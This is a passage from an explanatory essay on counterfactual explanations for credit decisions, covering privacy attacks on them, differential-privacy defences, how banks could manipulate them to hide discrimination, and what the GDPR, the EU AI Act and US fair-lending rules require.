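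A returned record does not include a name, but the recipient may still recognise the person. Sofie Goethals, Kenneth Sörensen and David Martens called this an explanation linkage attack in *The Privacy Issue of Counterfactual Explanations* (2023). Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that it would have approved a 52-year-old female vet in the same village with an income of £61,000. If the applicant knows the only vet who fits, they learn her income. In membership inference, by contrast, the attacker starts with the whole record and learns only whether the model was trained on it.

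Goethals and colleagues proposed k-anonymous counterfactuals as a defence. Their method replaces exact values with broader ones, such as an age of 45 to 55, until at least $k$ people in the data fit the description. This makes the explanation less precise, because the model might refuse some of the people who fit. The method makes it harder to single out one person, but unlike differential privacy, it puts no mathematical limit on membership inference.

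### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the distribution of a procedure's outputs. Replacing one record can multiply the probability of any output by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, so a smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy.

Pawelczyk and colleagues proved what this implies for their game. If the procedure that generates recourse is differentially private, the attacker is at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times as likely to flag a record when it was in the training data as when it was not. The true positive rate is therefore at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times the false positive rate. The proof turns this into a limit on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of members correctly flagged and the share of non-members correctly cleared:

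$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1 - e^{-\epsilon}}{2}$$

Guessing gives 0.5. The limit is about 0.55 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and 0.82 when $\epsilon$ is 1. The 0.82 limit is not very reassuring, since the best attack on real data in the 2023 paper reached only 0.64 without any privacy protection. The limit on the true positive rate is more useful. With $\epsilon$ at 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker could expect to identify at most 2.7% of members, about half of the 5.1% identified on HELOC.

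Private training adds noise, which makes the model less accurate, and Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that it could also move the decision boundary and make recourse harder to achieve. When Ezzeddine and colleagues trained their EEG model privately, its accuracy fell from 96% to 90% with $\epsilon$ at 10, and to 82% at the stricter setting of 1. On a dataset of indoor locations, where the unprotected model made almost no errors, accuracy at the stricter setting was 40%. Recourse was less affected, and on the EEG data the average size of the recommended changes stayed about the same at every privacy level they tested.

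The guarantee covers recourse only if the whole procedure is private, including the search for counterfactuals. A search that uses only a privately trained model has the same protection as the model. C-CHVAE would also need private training for its generative model. Ezzeddine and colleagues made only the predictive model private, and generated counterfactuals with NICE, a method that finds a similar training record with the desired outcome and copies values from it. With $\epsilon$ at 3, their attack's accuracy on the EEG data rose from 27% to 79% once the attacker could see the counterfactuals, slightly above the 77% for the unprotected model. Their experiment shows that a private model does not protect people if the explanation software still uses their raw records, but it does not test a fully private recourse procedure.

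Lakkaraju has since worked on such procedures, co-authoring *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) with Catherine Huang and others. Babaei and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative: giving everyone the same few typical examples of approved records. This would leave an attacker with far fewer counterfactuals to study, but applicants would no longer get advice based on their own circumstances.

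## What the findings mean for laws that require explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 to address a legal problem. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was about to take effect, and lawyers disagreed about whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. A right to look inside the model faced several objections: few people would understand what they saw, companies would have to give up trade secrets, and applicants might learn to game the system. A counterfactual avoids most of these problems because the bank discloses only one fact about how its model behaves. The applicant can still understand, contest and act on the decision.

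An explanation mandate is a legal duty to give people reasons for, or information about, an automated decision. The legal importance of the findings in Lakkaraju's two papers depends on what each mandate requires a company to disclose.

### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. This right has exceptions, for example when the person has consented, but even then they can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in its preamble, which is not binding.

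The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. Yet the information the agency gave CK suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it refused to disclose more, citing trade secrecy. It could not argue that the operator alone had made the decision because, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the Court had held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it.

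The CJEU ruled that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

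This comes close to approving counterfactual explanations, but the Court left the decision to the Austrian judges and did not require the variation to be the smallest one that would change the result. A company could also meet this description by telling CK how many points each factor added to her score.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had said that, to check the explanation, CK would need the scoring formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Such a list could expose other people's data. The Court held that a company concerned about other people's data or trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a general rule that denies access to trade secrets.

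Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a human has the final say. Someone adversely affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's federation, confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so people will probably still rely mainly on the GDPR for explanations of fully automated refusals.

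It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed the main high-risk rules. For credit scoring, they now apply from 2 December 2027. The amendment also postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has no effect until the classification rules apply.

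### American notices of refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. A 2022 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, applied this duty to complex algorithms. A lender must disclose the principal reasons it actually relied on, without omitting any or substituting the nearest item on a sample form. It does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The bureau concluded that a lender may not use a model so opaque that the lender cannot identify accurate reasons.

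The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on the use of sample forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final, because the bureau was still reviewing its guidance. The duty to give reasons remains, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. Lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) argue that companies that ignore the law still risk private lawsuits, and that the bureau's earlier reasoning can still persuade a court.

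The bureau has since changed Regulation B itself. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed on 29 October 2026 against three of the changes. One of the three ends lenders' liability for policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. Ending this liability matters for audits of recourse, though none of the three changes concerns the notices.

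States are adding their own duties. In *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, Crosman (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They will also have to show refused applicants all the data the AI used and let them correct mistakes.

### True explanations and unequal treatment

Neither of Lakkaraju's papers tested a legal notice, so applying their findings to these laws requires inference from how the experiments worked. In the 2021 manipulation, every counterfactual is true. A regulator who ran a refused woman's counterfactual through the model would learn that the change works, but not that a much smaller change would also have worked, or that the bank had told a man about the smaller one.

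The European right may not cover the hidden step, because it applies to the procedure the company used to reach its decision. In the 2021 scenario, the bank alters a man's age by half a year only after it has made its decision, when it searches for advice to give him. The bank could therefore explain its decision fully and honestly without mentioning the alteration. The right also belongs to individuals, but the unequal treatment becomes visible only when someone compares the advice given to many men and women.

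American notices are less exposed to the manipulation because they don't have to include recourse. But a lender that used a counterfactual to choose the reasons it gives could break the rule against omissions. For example, the model would approve the £30,000 applicant with either a higher income or less debt. The search stops at the higher income, so a notice based on its result would not mention debt, even if debt was also a principal reason for the refusal.

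In a note to the circular, the CFPB warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. This applies to LIME and SHAP. The check does not protect against the 2021 manipulation, because a true counterfactual passes it easily.

A bank that secretly gives easier advice to men treats applicants differently because of their sex, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits in every aspect of a credit transaction. But an auditor may be unable to prove this different treatment. If the auditor finds only that the bank's advice to women is harder to follow on average, that is evidence of a discriminatory effect, which would no longer be enough under the changed Regulation B.

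### What the amounts reveal

The attacks in the 2023 paper require the distance between a person's record and its counterfactual. An American notice that lists "income" and "length of employment" as reasons doesn't include that distance, so it is much less useful to an attacker. It is also less useful to the applicant, who cannot tell whether they need to earn £1,000 more or £15,000 more. The kind of explanation the EU's Court suggested for CK is more useful to her because it includes amounts, but the attacks also require those amounts. Colorado's law falls between the two because it gives the applicant a copy of the record, which the attacker must also have, but does not require a counterfactual to compare it with.

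Privacy risk is a weak reason for withholding amounts from an explanation, because the attacks by Pawelczyk and colleagues rarely did better than guessing on real data. If only the applicant receives the explanation, they can at most infer something about their own record. The danger arises when an outsider obtains both the record and the explanation.

The legal problem is more direct when software returns a real customer's record as the counterfactual, because the explanation then contains another person's data. Under the Court's procedure for such cases, a bank that wanted to withhold the record for that reason would have to submit it to an authority or court. Constructing a counterfactual that does not copy anyone's record would be simpler.

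### Explanations and the right to be forgotten

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased. *Towards Bridging the Gaps* (2023), by Satyapriya Krishna, Jiaqi Ma and Himabindu Lakkaraju, studies how this right can conflict with explanations. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan and tells them that an income of £45,000 would secure it. Some former customers then ask the bank to delete their records, and it retrains its model without those records. The new model requires £47,000, so the applicant, who has spent a year reaching £45,000, is refused again.

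To prepare for deletions, the researchers search for a counterfactual that would still work after the most damaging removal of a limited number of training records. Checking every possible set of deletions would take too long, so they use an approximation. They proved that the resulting advice withstands such deletions for linear models and some types of non-linear model, but the applicant may have to make a larger change to leave a margin of safety.

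They describe the problem as a violation of the right to explanation, but the 2025 judgment suggests a narrower reading. The CJEU held that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. The bank's statement remains a correct explanation of the original refusal even after the model changes. The applicant loses a dependable route to approval, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted explanations to provide but the Court did not promise.

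### Competing responses

One response is to keep explanation mandates and improve the methods that companies use to meet them. A regulator could require random noise at the start of each search for a counterfactual, the most effective defence in the 2021 experiments. Companies could also protect the people in their training data when they generate recourse. *Privacy-Preserving Algorithmic Recourse* (Pentyala, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at J.P. Morgan, proposes a method that trains the model with differential privacy, sorts the training records into clusters and adds noise to the centre of each cluster. The method then links nearby centres and looks for the shortest path from the one closest to the applicant to one that the model approves. Applicants see only noisy centres, so the company can answer any number of requests without weakening the privacy guarantee.

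This method builds on FACE, which Slack and colleagues do not class as hill-climbing, so their manipulation would not directly apply to it. But a company can choose among many methods. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou compared the advice that different methods gave one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One method changed only the applicant's bank account status, another changed only their other investments, and a third changed all fourteen features, including sex. A company that wanted to hide discrimination could pick a method whose advice never includes sex, or set the software to leave it out. Better methods would help only if the law also limited this choice.

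Laws could also require models that people can understand directly, such as small decision trees. An auditor could then read the easiest route to approval from the model instead of relying on a search. Goethals and colleagues saw no manipulation problem with such models, although they thought the question needed more research. The usual objection is that complex models predict better, and a lender using a less accurate model would refuse some people who would have repaid. Simple models wouldn't guarantee privacy either, since the distance attacks also worked on logistic regression when the data had many features. The withdrawn American circular allowed complex models as long as the lender could still identify its actual reasons.

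Regulators could instead inspect the model. European data protection authorities can already demand all the personal data and other information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of secrecy. With access to the model, an authority could search for the easiest recourse and compare it with the advice that men and women received. With a thorough enough search, the comparison would expose the 2021 manipulation, even if the bank never disclosed how it had altered the men's records. The authority would also need the bank's records of past advice, because the model does not show what the bank told anyone.

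Such inspections need skilled staff, and enforcement of the AI Act has started slowly. The Act required EU countries to designate supervisory authorities by August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum found in 2026 that several had not done so. Inspections would also happen only occasionally, whereas an explanation mandate gives every refused applicant something to act on.

Sebastian Bordt and colleagues gave the most sceptical response in 2022, arguing that after-the-fact explanations fail when the parties' interests conflict. They distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings, as Goethals and colleagues summarise. Data scientists debugging their own company's model want the most informative explanation, so having several to choose from helps them, but a bank accused of discrimination has a reason to choose the one that makes it look best. A complex model's decision often has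 no single true internal reason, so it is hard to prove that the bank chose wrongly. The 2021 manipulation supports this argument, because the bank deceives the auditor using only true counterfactuals.

The best reply is that even an imperfect explanation can constrain a company. American courts have reasoned that lenders who must explain their refusals are less likely to discriminate. An applicant can also check a specific reason against the facts and may find, for example, that the lender recorded the wrong income. CK's case supports both sides. The information she received was apparently wrong, but it conflicted with the refusal, which gave her grounds to challenge the agency. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but more than five years later she was still in court seeking an adequate explanation.
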